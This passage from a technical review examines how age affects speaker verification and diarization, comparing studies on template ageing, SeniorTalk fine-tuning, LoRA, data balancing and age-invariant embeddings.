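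One of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate ageing from changes in recording equipment. They trained a small network to predict how many years lay between two recordings of the same member, using the recordings' embeddings. For recordings 14 years apart, it predicted about 8.5 to 10 years with embeddings from two general speech models. They interpret this as a trace of ageing. However, every member who spoke in both 2010 and 2024 used the chamber's equipment of those years, so the network could have learned the date from the sound of the hall.

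With ECAPA-TDNN embeddings, the predictions stayed flat however much time had passed. Verification training teaches a network to ignore anything that varies within one person, so these embeddings may carry little information about age or equipment. But a ResNet trained for verification did retain some information about age, because Qin and colleagues could sort its embeddings into seven age groups with 82% accuracy.

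A change of equipment should lower impostor scores as well as genuine ones, because it should make any two recordings less alike. Impostor scores have barely moved in the longitudinal studies, which suggests that equipment does not fully explain the fall in genuine scores. This evidence is weak, though, because impostor scores are already close to their minimum and have little room to fall.

### Drift after the age of 60

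Researchers disagree about whether template ageing is worse in old age. Kelly and Harte (2011), in *Effects of Long-Term Ageing on Speaker Verification*, followed a small group of speakers and found that scores fell faster after 60. Ai and colleagues divided 226 English speakers into five age groups and found the least deterioration among those over 60. They tested each group with ERes2Net-large, their most accurate network on VoxCeleb.

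| Age group | Speakers | EER, 0 years | EER, 10 years | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 92 | 4.12% | 5.24% | 1.12 |
| 30–40 | 77 | 3.43% | 4.93% | 1.50 |
| 40–50 | 31 | 2.57% | 4.24% | 1.67 |
| 50–60 | 16 | 2.58% | 3.75% | 1.17 |
| Over 60 | 10 | 2.82% | 3.12% | 0.30 |

The over-60 group began at about the same EER as people in their forties and fifties, so different starting points do not explain the contrast. Its relative increase was also the smallest, at 11% compared with 65% for people in their forties.

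A more serious objection is that the group over 60 has only ten people. If each supplies a tenth of the genuine trials, one person whose false rejection rate rose by 20 points would add two points to the group's rate, and perhaps one point to its EER. Two such people could erase the group's advantage over every other group. Ai and colleagues do not report how many of the ten have recordings a full ten years apart.

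The age groups are approximate. Software estimated each speaker's age from the video and assigned the speaker to one group, but anyone recorded over ten years moves from one decade of life to the next. A speaker in the 50–60 group may have made half of the recordings after 60. Who keeps posting probably affects the results too, because people over 60 who still post videos every week ten years later are likely to have steadier voices than most people their age.

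Kamel and colleagues' results by age group point weakly in the same direction as Ai and colleagues'. As the time gap grew from zero to five years, the mean EER rose from 16.8% to 18.8% for young speakers, from 16.3% to 16.9% for middle-aged ones and from 16.7% to 16.8% for older ones. But the EER was higher at three years than at five for both middle-aged speakers (18.7%) and older ones (17.9%). Each figure is based on only about 620 trials per network, so swings of that size are probably noise.

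The two findings may also apply to different situations. *Automatic Recognition of Ageing Speakers* (Kelly, 2014) describes a database of 26 people with recordings 28 to 58 years apart, and Ai and colleagues report fewer than ten recordings per speaker. If the 2011 recordings had a similar structure, a speaker's recordings from after 60 were also those furthest from enrolment and made on the most different equipment. Scores would then appear to fall faster after 60, whatever the cause, if they fall faster as time since enrolment increases. The over-60s in VoxAging enrolled at about that age, and the study followed them for ten years at most. A man who enrolled at 35 could therefore become much harder to recognise after 60, even if a woman who enrols at 62 remains recognisable at 72.

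Sex could also explain some of the difference. The Icelandic pitch data make a faster drift after 60 more plausible in men and a slower one more plausible in women, but Ai and colleagues do not report how many men and women are in each age group. The systems differ too, since Kelly and Harte's study predates neural speaker embeddings.

VoxKnesset would be the best source for answering the question, because it has verified birth years, members aged up to 81 and more older adults than most collections. But Marmor and colleagues report their verification results only by time gap, for all ages together. The recordings of 47 members span more than ten years, and splitting these members by age and sex would leave groups about as small as the ten people in VoxAging.

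## Diarization of older speakers before and after fine-tuning

Diarization compares parts of a single recording with each other, so the time since a speaker enrolled does not affect it. The speakers' ages can affect it, as can the recording conditions and the system's training data. Two research groups have tested diarization on SeniorTalk, the corpus of Mandarin conversations between people aged 75 to 85. Both report lower error rates after further training on older speakers, but they retrained different parts of the system.

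### Fine-tuned embeddings in the pyannote pipeline

Chen and colleagues used pyannote, an open-source diarization toolkit whose pipeline consists of a segmentation network, which finds the speech, an embedding network and a clustering step. The default embedding network is a ResNet trained on VoxCeleb and not adapted to older voices. The researchers ran the pipeline with this network and then with each of the three networks they had fine-tuned for their verification test, leaving the segmentation network unchanged.

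Fine-tuning starts from the weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, that earlier training produced. The network processes a batch of new examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its answers are, and each weight $w$ moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The networks trained on about 30 hours of single sentences for 20 passes, in batches of 128. The diarization test used the same 20 held-out people as the verification test, but with their whole conversations.

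| Embedding network | Fine-tuned on SeniorTalk | DER | Speaker confusion | DER minus confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (pyannote default) | no | 33.1% | 16.8% | 16.3 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | yes | 27.8% | 11.5% | 16.3 |
| ResNet-TDNN | yes | 43.4% | 27.1% | 16.3 |
| x-vector | yes | 53.0% | 36.7% | 16.3 |

Chen and colleagues take the 5.3-point advantage of fine-tuned ECAPA-TDNN over the default as evidence that their corpus improves diarization of older speakers, but the comparison cannot show this because it changes both the network and the training data. It includes neither ECAPA-TDNN without fine-tuning nor the default ResNet with it. ECAPA-TDNN may be the better network for the task. Dawalatabad, Ravanelli and colleagues (2021), in *ECAPA-TDNN Embeddings for Speaker Diarization*, had already found its embeddings robust with both close and distant microphones, without special attention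 to age. The other two fine-tuned networks did far worse than the default, and the three fine-tuned networks differed by up to 25 points, about five times the claimed gain.

With cosine scoring, the equal error rates (EERs) of the fine-tuned ResNet-TDNN and ECAPA-TDNN were only 1.3 points apart, yet ResNet-TDNN confused speakers more than twice as often in diarization. Chen and colleagues suggest that ECAPA-TDNN copes better with noise and overlapping speech, which they had removed from the verification test. The clustering step may also have suited one network's scores better than another's. *Adapting Speaker Embeddings for Speaker Diarisation* (2021) tested two clustering methods with the same embeddings on a set of difficult recordings not chosen for age. Speaker confusion was 18.7% with spectral clustering and 13.2% with the method that merges the most similar clusters step by step. Three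 changes to the embeddings then lowered these figures to 8.3% and 9.0% respectively. Confusion as high as in SeniorTalk therefore also occurs without an elderly population, and engineers can halve it without training on older speakers.

If two people talk equally in a conversation, a system that attributes all the speech to one of them has a confusion rate of about 50%. The x-vector's 36.7% is closer to that than to an accurate result.

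The last column of the table gives the diarization error rate (DER) minus speaker confusion, which leaves missed speech and false alarms. These speech detection errors total 16.3 points for every embedding network because the segmentation network was always the same. Even perfect embeddings would therefore have left a DER of 16.3%. In the default pipeline, these errors made up half of the total.

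Many of the detection errors were close to the edges of utterances. When Chen and colleagues ignored errors within 0.25 seconds of a boundary, the detection part of the error rate fell from 16.3 to 11.5 points, while speaker confusion in the default pipeline stayed between 16.8% and 16.9%.

### Training on adults, on all ages and on older speakers

Xu and colleagues adapted the part that Chen and colleagues had left unchanged. Their system is a hybrid like the one in *DiariZen Explained*, and its end-to-end network has two parts. A large encoder, pretrained on other tasks, turns the sound into a sequence of features. A much smaller network takes these features as input. It has four Conformer layers, which combine attention over the whole window with filters for short-range patterns, and an output layer that labels each frame with the active speakers.

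The researchers compared encoders from two families, Whisper and WavLM. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed multilingual speech. WavLM was trained on 94,000 hours of untranscribed audio to predict hidden stretches of the signal. The researchers also used a version of WavLM released with the DiariZen toolkit, which others had already fine-tuned on 638 hours of multi-speaker conversations.

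Every run used the same embedding network, pyannote's default ResNet-34, which was trained on celebrity speech and never adapted to older voices. The clustering step could return two to eight speakers and required at least 30 segments in each cluster.

| Corpus | Speakers | Training hours | Test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | adults in meetings | 79.7 | 9.1 |
| AISHELL-4 | adults in meetings | 97.2 | 12.7 |
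| AliMeeting | adults in meetings | 111.4 | 10.8 |
| SeniorTalk | pairs of people aged 75 to 85 | 44.2 | 5.7 |
| Playlogue | children aged 3 to 5 with adults | 16.5 | 6.9 |

The meetings are in English or Mandarin, with two to seven speakers and a distant microphone. The paper's table of corpora lists 90 training, 10 validation and 10 test conversations for SeniorTalk, but the corpus has only 101. If the 90 were right, some test or validation conversations would also have been in the training set. The 90 is probably a mistake, because the hours add up to the correct total of 55.5, and the 44.2 hours of training data come to about 80 conversations at the corpus's average of 33 minutes.

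Xu and colleagues trained the system in three ways. For adult-only training, they used the three meeting corpora, then tested the system zero-shot on the older adults and the children. For combined training, they used all five corpora together. For fine-tuning, they took the system trained on adults and trained it further on either SeniorTalk or Playlogue alone. They scored the results strictly, with no collar and with overlapping speech included. The table gives the DER for adult-only and combined training, with the meeting figures averaged over the three corpora.

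| Encoder and window | Adult-only: meetings | Adult-only: SeniorTalk | All ages: meetings | All ages: SeniorTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM-Base+, 8 s | 17.0% | 24.4% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| WavLM-Large, 8 s | 16.8% | 22.7% | 16.4% | 13.4% |
| Whisper-Base, 8 s | 16.1% | 22.5% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| Whisper-Small, 8 s | 15.5% | 23.4% | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| Whisper-Medium, 8 s | 14.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
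| Whisper-Medium, 16 s | 14.6% | 21.4% | 14.1% | 11.6% |
| WavLM-DiariZen, 16 s | 12.0% | 18.0% | 12.2% | 11.4% |

After adult-only training, every system's DER was 6 to 8 points higher on SeniorTalk than on meetings. Adding SeniorTalk to the training data lowered DER on SeniorTalk by 7 to 10 points, even though it supplied only about an eighth of the 349 training hours. DER on meetings changed by at most half a point in either direction.

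Whisper-Medium with the 8-second window, which the paper covers in most detail, had a DER on SeniorTalk of 22.1% after adult-only training, 13.0% after combined training and 11.2% after fine-tuning on SeniorTalk. The DiariZen model, which had already been trained on far more conversations, improved only slightly more with fine-tuning than with combined training. Xu and colleagues suggest that Whisper benefits more from fine-tuning because its earlier training material was larger and more varied.

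In combined training, the 16-second window alone lowered Whisper-Medium's DER on SeniorTalk from 13.0% to 11.6%. The training voices were the same, and the gain probably comes from the better embeddings that longer windows allow.

SeniorTalk has only ten test conversations, so small differences mean little. If the DER varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of ten would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 22.1% to 11.2% on the same recordings, but it could explain the difference between 13.0% and 11.2%.

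### Frozen encoders, LoRA and full updating

In all these runs the encoder was frozen, so training changed only the Conformer and output layers. Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of changing the encoder.

Full updating allows every weight in the encoder to change, so a few dozen hours of new data can overwrite what the encoder learned from hundreds of thousands of hours. To reduce this risk, the researchers set the encoder's learning rate to 0.00002, one-fiftieth of the rate for the upper layers.

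Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Most of an encoder's weights sit in large matrices. If $W$ is such a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be, and here it was 16. Whisper-Medium's feed-forward layers, to which the researchers applied the method, connect 1,024 values with 4,096. The full matrix has about 4.2 million weights. The correction has 16 × (1,024 + 4,096), or about 82,000, which is 2% as many.

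| Training data | Encoder | Meetings | SeniorTalk | Playlogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | frozen | 14.7% | 22.1% | 72.0% |
| Adults only | LoRA | 14.8% | 22.2% | 67.6% |
| Adults only | full updating | 15.5% | 22.2% | 67.6% |
| All ages | frozen | 14.8% | 13.0% | 44.4% |
| All ages | LoRA | 14.6% | 11.6% | 41.9% |
| All ages | full updating | 15.1% | 12.0% | 45.8% |
| Adults, then the target group | frozen | – | 11.2% | 40.7% |
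| Adults, then the target group | LoRA | – | 11.3% | 40.0% |
| Adults, then the target group | full updating | – | 11.4% | 41.6% |

In combined training, LoRA lowered the DER on SeniorTalk by 1.4 points. Full updating was worse than LoRA in nearly every comparison, which is consistent with the concern about overwriting. In the adult-only rows, the paper gives identical DERs for LoRA and full updating on both SeniorTalk and Playlogue, but the percentage changes beside them differ, and the change for full updating on Playlogue implies a DER of about 76%. One row may contain figures copied from the other, so these results need some caution.

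The third regime gives the most informative result for older speakers, because it kept the encoder frozen and did as well as the other two. The features Whisper learned from general speech were good enough to bring the DER down to 11.2%, though the system needed new upper layers to turn these features into decisions about who is speaking in each frame. If Whisper had represented very old voices badly, changing the encoder should have helped.

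### Which errors fine-tuning removed

Xu and colleagues broke down the DER of Whisper-Medium with the 8-second window before and after the third regime:

| Test corpus | Training | Missed speech | False alarms | Speaker confusion | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeniorTalk | adults only | 5.8% | 11.6% | 4.7% | 22.1% |
| SeniorTalk | then SeniorTalk | 1.0% | 2.8% | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Playlogue | adults only | 26.8% | 37.6% | 7.7% | 72.0% |
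| Playlogue | then Playlogue | 15.0% | 15.9% | 9.8% | 40.7% |

On SeniorTalk, fine-tuning cut detection errors by 13.6 points but increased confusion between speakers by 2.7 points. Confusion rose from a fifth of the DER to two thirds. Fine-tuning thus made the system better at detecting when someone was speaking in these recordings, but not at telling older voices apart.

The researchers think that confusion probably rose because the system missed less speech. Missed speech cannot be assigned to the wrong person, so detecting more speech creates new opportunities for confusion. This explanation only barely fits the figures. Missed speech fell by 4.8 points, so more than half of the newly detected speech would have to have gone to the wrong speaker to add 2.7 points of confusion, which is no better than guessing between two people. That could happen if the new speech was mostly murmured replies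 and overlapping speech, which contain very little information that an embedding network can use to identify a speaker. Otherwise, fine-tuning must also have made the system worse at assigning speech that it had already detected.

Xu and colleagues' 4.7% confusion before fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' suggestion that ageing makes men's and women's voices harder to tell apart. Chen and colleagues measured 16.8% confusion with the default pyannote pipeline, more than three times as much, though both groups used the same embedding network on the same corpus without adapting it. If very old voices were too alike for this network, both systems should have struggled. The two groups may have scored overlapping speech differently, but that is unlikely to account for a 12-point gap.

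The difference more plausibly comes from the rest of the pipeline. Diarization systems commonly split one speaker into several. *ShobdoSetu* (2026), which describes a diarization system for long Bengali recordings, reports this as the main error of the unmodified pyannote 3.1 pipeline. Merging neighbouring segments lowered the pipeline's DER from 41.0% to 29.0%. The minimum cluster size in Xu and colleagues' system would suppress many of the spurious speakers that such splitting creates.

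Before adaptation, speech detection on SeniorTalk was about equally bad in both studies, with errors of 16.3 points for pyannote and 17.4 points for the system trained on meetings. The two systems used different segmentation networks, neither of which had been trained on SeniorTalk.

Nobody has yet fine-tuned both parts of one system. After fine-tuning, speaker confusion is the largest remaining error at 7.4%, and it arises partly in an embedding network trained only on celebrities' speech. Testing the system before and after fine-tuning that network on older speakers, with everything else fixed, would show how much of this confusion better embeddings could remove.

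### Old voices or unfamiliar recordings

Xu and colleagues attribute the errors before fine-tuning largely to acoustic differences between age groups, which they argue make a system trained on other adults miss more of older people's speech. They also cite earlier work in which the DiariZen model did well on adult corpora it was not trained on, which suggests that it works on new recordings as long as the speakers are not very old or very young.

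The experiment confounds age with almost everything else about the recordings. The adults were recorded in meetings of up to seven people with a distant microphone, while the older people talked in pairs with a phone between them. A system fine-tuned on 80 of these paired conversations and tested on ten more adapts to the phones, the rooms, the dialects and how one team of 14 annotators marked the start and end of speech. No speaker appears in both the training and the test conversations, so the system cannot have memorised the test voices, but all the other conditions are the same in both.

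Age also explains the breakdown of errors poorly. Only a third of the detection errors were missed speech, which quiet, breathy voices could explain. The rest were false alarms, in which the system marked speech where the annotators had marked none. Xu and colleagues attribute these to noisier settings, yet Chen and colleagues describe the rooms as quiet.

Annotation differences may explain much of the improvement after fine-tuning. SeniorTalk's annotators cut the speech into sentences lasting 2.27 seconds on average. If a system starts each sentence a tenth of a second too early and ends it a tenth of a second too late, with silence on both sides, it adds 0.2 seconds of false alarm per sentence, which alone makes a DER of about 9%. A system trained on the meeting corpora would make this error if their annotators drew looser boundaries or left short pauses inside an utterance. Fine-tuning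 would correct it with a few hours of training data, and the correction would look like an improvement on older voices.

*Detecting Dementia from Long Neuropsychological Interviews* (Dawalatabad, Gong and colleagues, 2022) also shows how much such conventions can matter. The study used 92 recorded examinations of older people from the Framingham Heart Study. The original annotators had marked only when each speaker began, so each turn lasted until the next one and the silence in between counted as speech. A perfect speech detector scored against those labels would appear to miss a lot of speech. The researchers aligned the transcripts with the audio word by word to find where each turn ended.

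Age could still contribute to the false alarms, because older people made about three extra pauses a minute in the study by Kwak and colleagues. If each pause lasted half a second and the system labelled them all as speech, they would add 1.5 seconds of false alarm a minute, or roughly 3% of the speech. The system's false alarms were much higher, at 11.6%.

Recordings with no connection to old age show the same pattern of errors and similar gains:

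- In ShobdoSetu, fine-tuning only pyannote's segmentation network lowered the DER on Bengali recordings from 27.2% to 19.9%.
- *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* compares general and clinical conversations. Clinical speech had a higher DER with every system, largely because of false alarms and missed speech, and fine-tuning the segmentation network narrowed the gap without closing it. The paper links the errors to short turns and frequent overlap.
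- In counselling sessions, *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021) found that false alarms contributed most to the DER. Speaker confusion was below 8% on average, though above 45% in a few sessions.
- *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025) found missed speech to be the most common error for nearly all the current systems it tested on general conversations.

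For children, fine-tuning on Playlogue also cut missed speech and false alarms sharply and raised confusion slightly, even though children's voices differ from those of middle-aged adults in other ways than old voices do. A shared cause, such as unfamiliar recordings and labels, would explain this more simply than two separate effects of age.

The DER after fine-tuning was 11.2%, lower than the 14.7% that the same encoder reached on adult meetings. Two people near a phone are easier to follow than seven around a table, so comparing the meeting result with the DER before fine-tuning (22.1%) or after it does not show whether older voices are harder or easier to diarize.

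SeniorTalk's verification test lacked a matched group of younger adults. Such a group could also separate the two explanations here, if the same annotators labelled both age groups. Researchers could first test the system trained on meetings on both groups. If the younger pairs also had a DER of about 22%, age would not be the cause. Researchers could then fine-tune one copy of the system on the younger pairs and another on the older pairs, and test both on the older pairs. The difference between the two results would be the benefit of training on older voices, apart from the benefit of training on recordings from the same phones.

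### Clinical interviews and home visits

Researchers who want to analyse an older person's speech often have recordings that also contain an interviewer, so they need diarization first. Unlike SeniorTalk, these recordings usually pair an older speaker with a younger one. This helps because voices of different ages are easier to tell apart, as Doddington found for verification.

The lowest error rates come from cognitive tests in Cantonese. *Speaker-turn aware diarization for speech-based cognitive assessments* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested systems on 256 sessions with people aged 72 to 100, some healthy and some with mild to major cognitive disorders. Two phones recorded the sessions in a quiet office, at a distance from the participant. The researchers trained the embedding networks on telephone speech from about 5,000 people, which differed from the test recordings in language, speaker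 age and microphone.

A standard system with x-vector embeddings and PLDA scoring had a diarization error rate (DER) of 7.4%, made up of 2.7% missed speech, 1.8% false alarms and 2.9% confusion. A newer embedding network lowered the confusion to 2.4%. The researchers then replaced the scoring with a model that compares each short segment with the whole sequence of segments in the conversation, rather than with one other segment in isolation. This lets the model learn that neighbouring segments usually come from the same person. Combined with cosine scoring, it lowered confusion to 1.2% and the DER to 5.7%.

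This study did test whether training on matching recordings helps. The new scoring model had 1.7% confusion after training on general telephone conversations and 1.2% after training on other sessions of the same cognitive test. The half-point gain is small, and training on telephone conversations had already achieved most of the reduction in confusion. However, the evaluation was lenient. The researchers used a 0.25-second collar, left out overlapping speech and told the system that there were two speakers.

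Interviews in India produced much higher error rates under stricter rules. *Speaker Role and Language Diarization for Analyzing Multilingual Interviews for Language Proficiency* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 548 short recordings of 360 people aged 60 to 105. Each person told a familiar story, such as an episode of the *Ramayana*, in up to three languages. The system labels every 20 milliseconds as interviewer, respondent, silence or overlap, so it needs no clustering. It uses Whisper with LoRA, and the researchers trained and tested it in five rounds, with no speaker in both the training and test sets of any round. The team includes all three researchers from the study of children, adults and older adults.

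| Recordings | Ages | DER | Speaker confusion | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tests in Cantonese | 72–100 | 5.7–7.4% | 1.2–2.9% | 0.25 s collar, overlap ignored |
| Story interviews in India | 60–105 | 20.4–21.6% | 4.3–5.8% | no collar, overlap counted |
| SeniorTalk, Whisper-Medium trained on adults | 75–85 | 22.1% | 4.7% | no collar, overlap counted |
| SeniorTalk, the same system after fine-tuning | 75–85 | 11.2% | 7.4% | no collar, overlap counted |

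In the Indian interviews, missed speech and false alarms came to about 16 points of error even though the system had trained on the same kind of recording, so training on matching data does not always fix speech detection. The researchers had less than ten hours of audio in all, of varying quality, and they allowed annotators to misplace a boundary by up to 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, which strict scoring counts as errors.

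Interviewers produced only about 17% of the speech, so a system that labelled everyone as the respondent would have had a confusion rate of about 17%. The actual rate of 4.3% to 5.8% was two thirds to three quarters lower. The system's output was still good enough for the purpose. Respondents who spoke for a larger share of the recording received higher ratings for language proficiency, and this relationship was almost as strong with automatic labels as with manual ones.

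Evidence from memory clinics and home visits is less detailed. *Data augmentation using generative networks to identify dementia* (2020) reports a DER of 26.2%, without a breakdown, for an older kind of system at a Sheffield clinic where patients answered a virtual agent's questions. *Automation of Language Sample Analysis* (Liu, MacWhinney and colleagues, 2023) reports a "word-level diarization accuracy" of 93% for healthy people and 83% for people with language disorders. The paper counts marking when each word begins and ends as part of diarization, and the figures appear to measure this timing, so the ten-point gap should not be read as a difference in how well the system tells speakers apart.

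In recordings of home nursing visits, diarization accuracy varied widely with the recorder. *Audio Recording Patient-Nurse Verbal Communications in Home Health Care Settings* reports that Amazon's transcription service assigned 67.3% of words to the right person with one small recorder, 89.6% with another and 91.3% with a device that gives the patient and the nurse a microphone each. Each figure comes from three visits, and each recorder was used on different visits, so part of the difference may come from the conversations. The patients interviewed for the study had an average age of 60, and many people of that age would not count as old. Even so, the gap of more than 20 points between two recorders is larger than the improvement that fine-tuning produced on SeniorTalk.

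Diarization errors can distort later analyses in ways that the DER does not measure. In the Framingham recordings, a classifier scored one person's speech at a time for signs of dementia. Given a random participant with dementia and a random healthy one, it ranked them correctly 81.6% of the time from the participant's speech and 86.5% of the time from the examiner's. With only 21 dementia cases, the difference is uncertain, but the examiner's speech clearly contained clues, perhaps because examiners help people who are struggling. If diarization assigns some of the examiner's speech to the participant, dementia detection from the participant's speech can therefore appear more accurate than it is.

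The Cantonese study also examined how diarization affects dementia detection, but its classifier was too weak for a useful comparison. It was right for 77.9% of participants with the best automatic labels and 76.5% with manual ones. Calling everyone healthy would have been right for 82%, since 201 of the 244 participants were healthy.

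## Other ways to reduce the gap

Fine-tuning requires many recordings of older people and changes the network. Researchers have also changed the mix of speakers in the original training data, given each group its own network, removed age information from the embedding, and changed only how the system uses its scores. Most of these methods address either the age-group gap or template ageing, and a method that helps with one may not help with the other.

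### Balancing the training data

The mix of speakers in the training data can by itself create a gap between groups. The clearest evidence concerns sex. In *Improving Fairness in Speaker Verification via Group-Adapted Fusion Network*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2022) built training sets of 2,500 VoxCeleb2 speakers each and varied only the ratio of women to men. With nine women for every man, a small ResNet had an EER of 3.52% for women and 7.22% for men. With equal numbers, the gap was under 0.35 percentage points.

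The closest equivalent for age is *Improving Fairness in Speaker Recognition*, by Fenu, Medda and colleagues (2021). They used Common Voice recordings of 6,321 English and 1,298 Spanish speakers, and set the boundary between young and old at 40 to keep both groups large enough. For each language, they trained an x-vector network and a small ResNet on all the speakers, then on equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. The test set had 25 people from each group. The table gives the EERs when the impostor always came from the same age group as the target speaker.

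| Language and network | Over 40, all speakers | Over 40, balanced | Under 40, all speakers | Under 40, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, ResNet | 4.89% | 5.80% | 10.47% | 7.75% |
| English, x-vector | 4.70% | 4.69% | 11.69% | 11.66% |
| Spanish, ResNet | 6.58% | 7.17% | 5.40% | 5.88% |
| Spanish, x-vector | 6.70% | 6.98% | 5.75% | 5.91% |

Balance did not help the older speakers overall. The researchers also ran tests with same-sex impostors and with random impostors. Across all three tests, both networks and both languages, balance raised the older group's EER in nine of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in three.

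Older speakers had little disadvantage for age balancing to remove. In English, people over 40 had lower EERs than younger people before balancing, although they made up only about a quarter of the speakers. In Spanish, they were already a slight majority, so balancing discarded more of them than of the younger speakers.

The main drawback of this method is that it discards speakers. The smallest English group, women over 40, has 425 speakers, so four equal groups can include at most 1,700 of the 6,321. Adding speakers helped more than balancing the groups did. In all twelve comparisons, networks trained on English and Spanish together had a lower EER for older Spanish speakers than networks trained on Spanish alone, by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

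Fenu and colleagues also report that balancing the training data made false acceptance and false rejection rates more similar across groups in several cases. That would matter to a service with a single threshold, but they give no figures. Their older group starts at 40, so the study cannot show whether including more 75-year-olds in the training data would improve results for people of that age.

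### Separate networks for different groups

Shen and colleagues also proposed a remedy for cases where balanced data are unavailable. They train a base network on all speakers, then continue training one copy on women only and another on men only. For each trial, all three networks compute embeddings of both recordings, and a small fourth network combines the three resulting cosine scores into one. The system does not need the speaker's sex as an input, because every recording goes through all three networks.

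With nine women for every man in training, this fusion method lowered the men's EER from 7.22% to 5.88% and the women's from 3.52% to 3.12%, narrowing the gap from 3.70 to 2.76 percentage points. The combined system has three times as many parameters as the small ResNet, but size alone does not explain the gain, since a single network larger than the combined system improved on the small one by only about 5%. Training on equal numbers of men and women removed nearly all of the gap, compared with about a quarter for fusion.

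The researchers suggest that the method would also work for children and elderly people, but they tested neither. Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, tested a related design on children. They fine-tuned an ECAPA-TDNN network on 24 hours of speech from 866 children. Its EER fell from 30.65% to 8.90% on kindergarten children but rose from 0.80% to 7.01% on adults in VoxCeleb. To avoid this loss, they kept both networks and trained a classifier to estimate the probabilities $p_c$ and $p_a$ that a recording comes from a child or an adult. The final embedding joins the two networks' outputs, weighted by these probabilities:

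$$E = [\,p_c E_c \,;\; p_a E_a\,]$$

The joint system had an EER of 8.90% on kindergarten children and 1.89% on adults. It kept the full improvement for the youngest children but raised the adult EER by about one percentage point.

This design would probably work less well for old age. The numerator of the cosine score for two recordings is

$$p_c\,p_c'\,\langle E_c,E_c'\rangle + p_a\,p_a'\,\langle E_a,E_a'\rangle$$

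where the dashes mark the second recording. If the classifier is certain that one recording comes from a child and the other from an adult, both terms are zero, however alike the voices are. This is seldom a problem with young children, whose embeddings lie far from those of adults. The boundary between middle and old age is much less distinct. Even the speech model that Hernandez and colleagues built to predict age was off by nine years on average. A woman of 66 might fall on different sides of the boundary from one call to the next, and a man who enrolled at 58 would eventually cross it, which would make his template ageing worse.

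The design by Shen and colleagues avoids this problem, so it is the better candidate for older adults. Training its network would still require enough older speakers. Zheng and colleagues had 866 children, whereas SeniorTalk's training set has 182 people, and networks fine-tuned on those 182 showed signs of overfitting.

### Removing age from the embedding

Another approach is to train the network to ignore age. Xu, Mak and colleagues, in *Age-Invariant Speaker Embedding for Diarization of Cognitive Assessments*, did this for Cantonese cognitive tests in which a younger assessor examines someone aged 72 to 100. They added a second classifier to an x-vector network, which guesses from the embedding whether the speaker is under or over 60. The training objective is

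$$E(\theta_e,\theta_s,\theta_a) = \sum_t L_s^t(\theta_e,\theta_s) - \lambda \sum_t L_a^t(\theta_e,\theta_a)$$

where $L_s$ is the loss for identifying the speaker, $L_a$ the loss for guessing the age group, and $\lambda$ the weight of the second term. The parameters $\theta_e$, $\theta_s$ and $\theta_a$ belong to the embedding network, the speaker classifier and the age classifier. The age classifier learns to make $L_a$ small, while the embedding network learns to make it large. In practice, a layer between the two reverses the sign of the gradient on its way back to the embedding network, so each weight there moves in the direction that makes age harder to guess. Engineers call this adversarial training.

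The researchers trained on English telephone calls and interviews from 1,781 speakers of known age and tested on 67 sessions.

| Embedding | DER | Speaker confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.85% | 4.4% |
| Trained to include age | 16.92% | 13.4% |
| Trained on age alone | 14.04% | 10.5% |
| Trained to exclude age | 4.92% | 1.4% |

An ordinary network trained on 4,979 speakers of unknown age had a DER of 6.39%. Removing age therefore lowered DER more than nearly tripling the number of speakers did.

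The result is surprising, because the difference in age between assessor and participant should make them easier to separate. Xu, Mak and colleagues blame the shortage of speakers over 60 in the training data. The 1.5-second segments that the system compares may also be too short. If the age information it extracts for a person changes from one segment to the next, it will scatter that person's segments. The evaluation was lenient, with a 0.25-second collar and the number of speakers given in advance, and it included no pairs of younger people.

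The same technique did not work for verification across long time gaps. Qin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Age Speaker Verification*, applied gradient reversal to a ResNet and found almost no change. They then tried a more elaborate method, which assumes that an embedding is the sum of an identity part and an age part:

$$z = z_{id} + z_{age}$$

A separate module estimates $z_{age}$ from an earlier layer, where more detail is available, and the network subtracts it. One classifier trains $z_{age}$ to predict the speaker's age group, and another, with gradient reversal, removes the remaining age information from $z_{id}$. The age labels were again estimated from faces. The table gives the EERs on VoxCeleb's standard hard list and on the lists with long gaps between the genuine recordings.

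| Minimum gap | Ordinary ResNet | Gradient reversal only | Age part subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hard list | 1.94% | 1.93% | 1.97% |
| 5 years | 3.41% | 3.41% | 3.44% |
| 10 years | 4.97% | 4.95% | 4.82% |
| 15 years | 8.03% | 8.02% | 7.52% |
| 20 years | 10.42% | 10.61% | 9.52% |

The method helps only at gaps of ten years or more, and the 20-year list has just 85 enrolled speakers. A change unrelated to age, using a loss function that enforces a margin between different speakers, helped far more. The ordinary ResNet in the table uses this loss. With a plain loss function, its EER on the 20-year list was 14.89%. This agrees with the finding by Ai and colleagues that more accurate networks also lose less accuracy over time.

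Removing age information also discards a cue that helps distinguish speakers. Removing all of it could multiply false acceptances by up to 2.4 at a fixed threshold in a population aged 20 to 80, according to the rough estimate derived from Doddington's figures.

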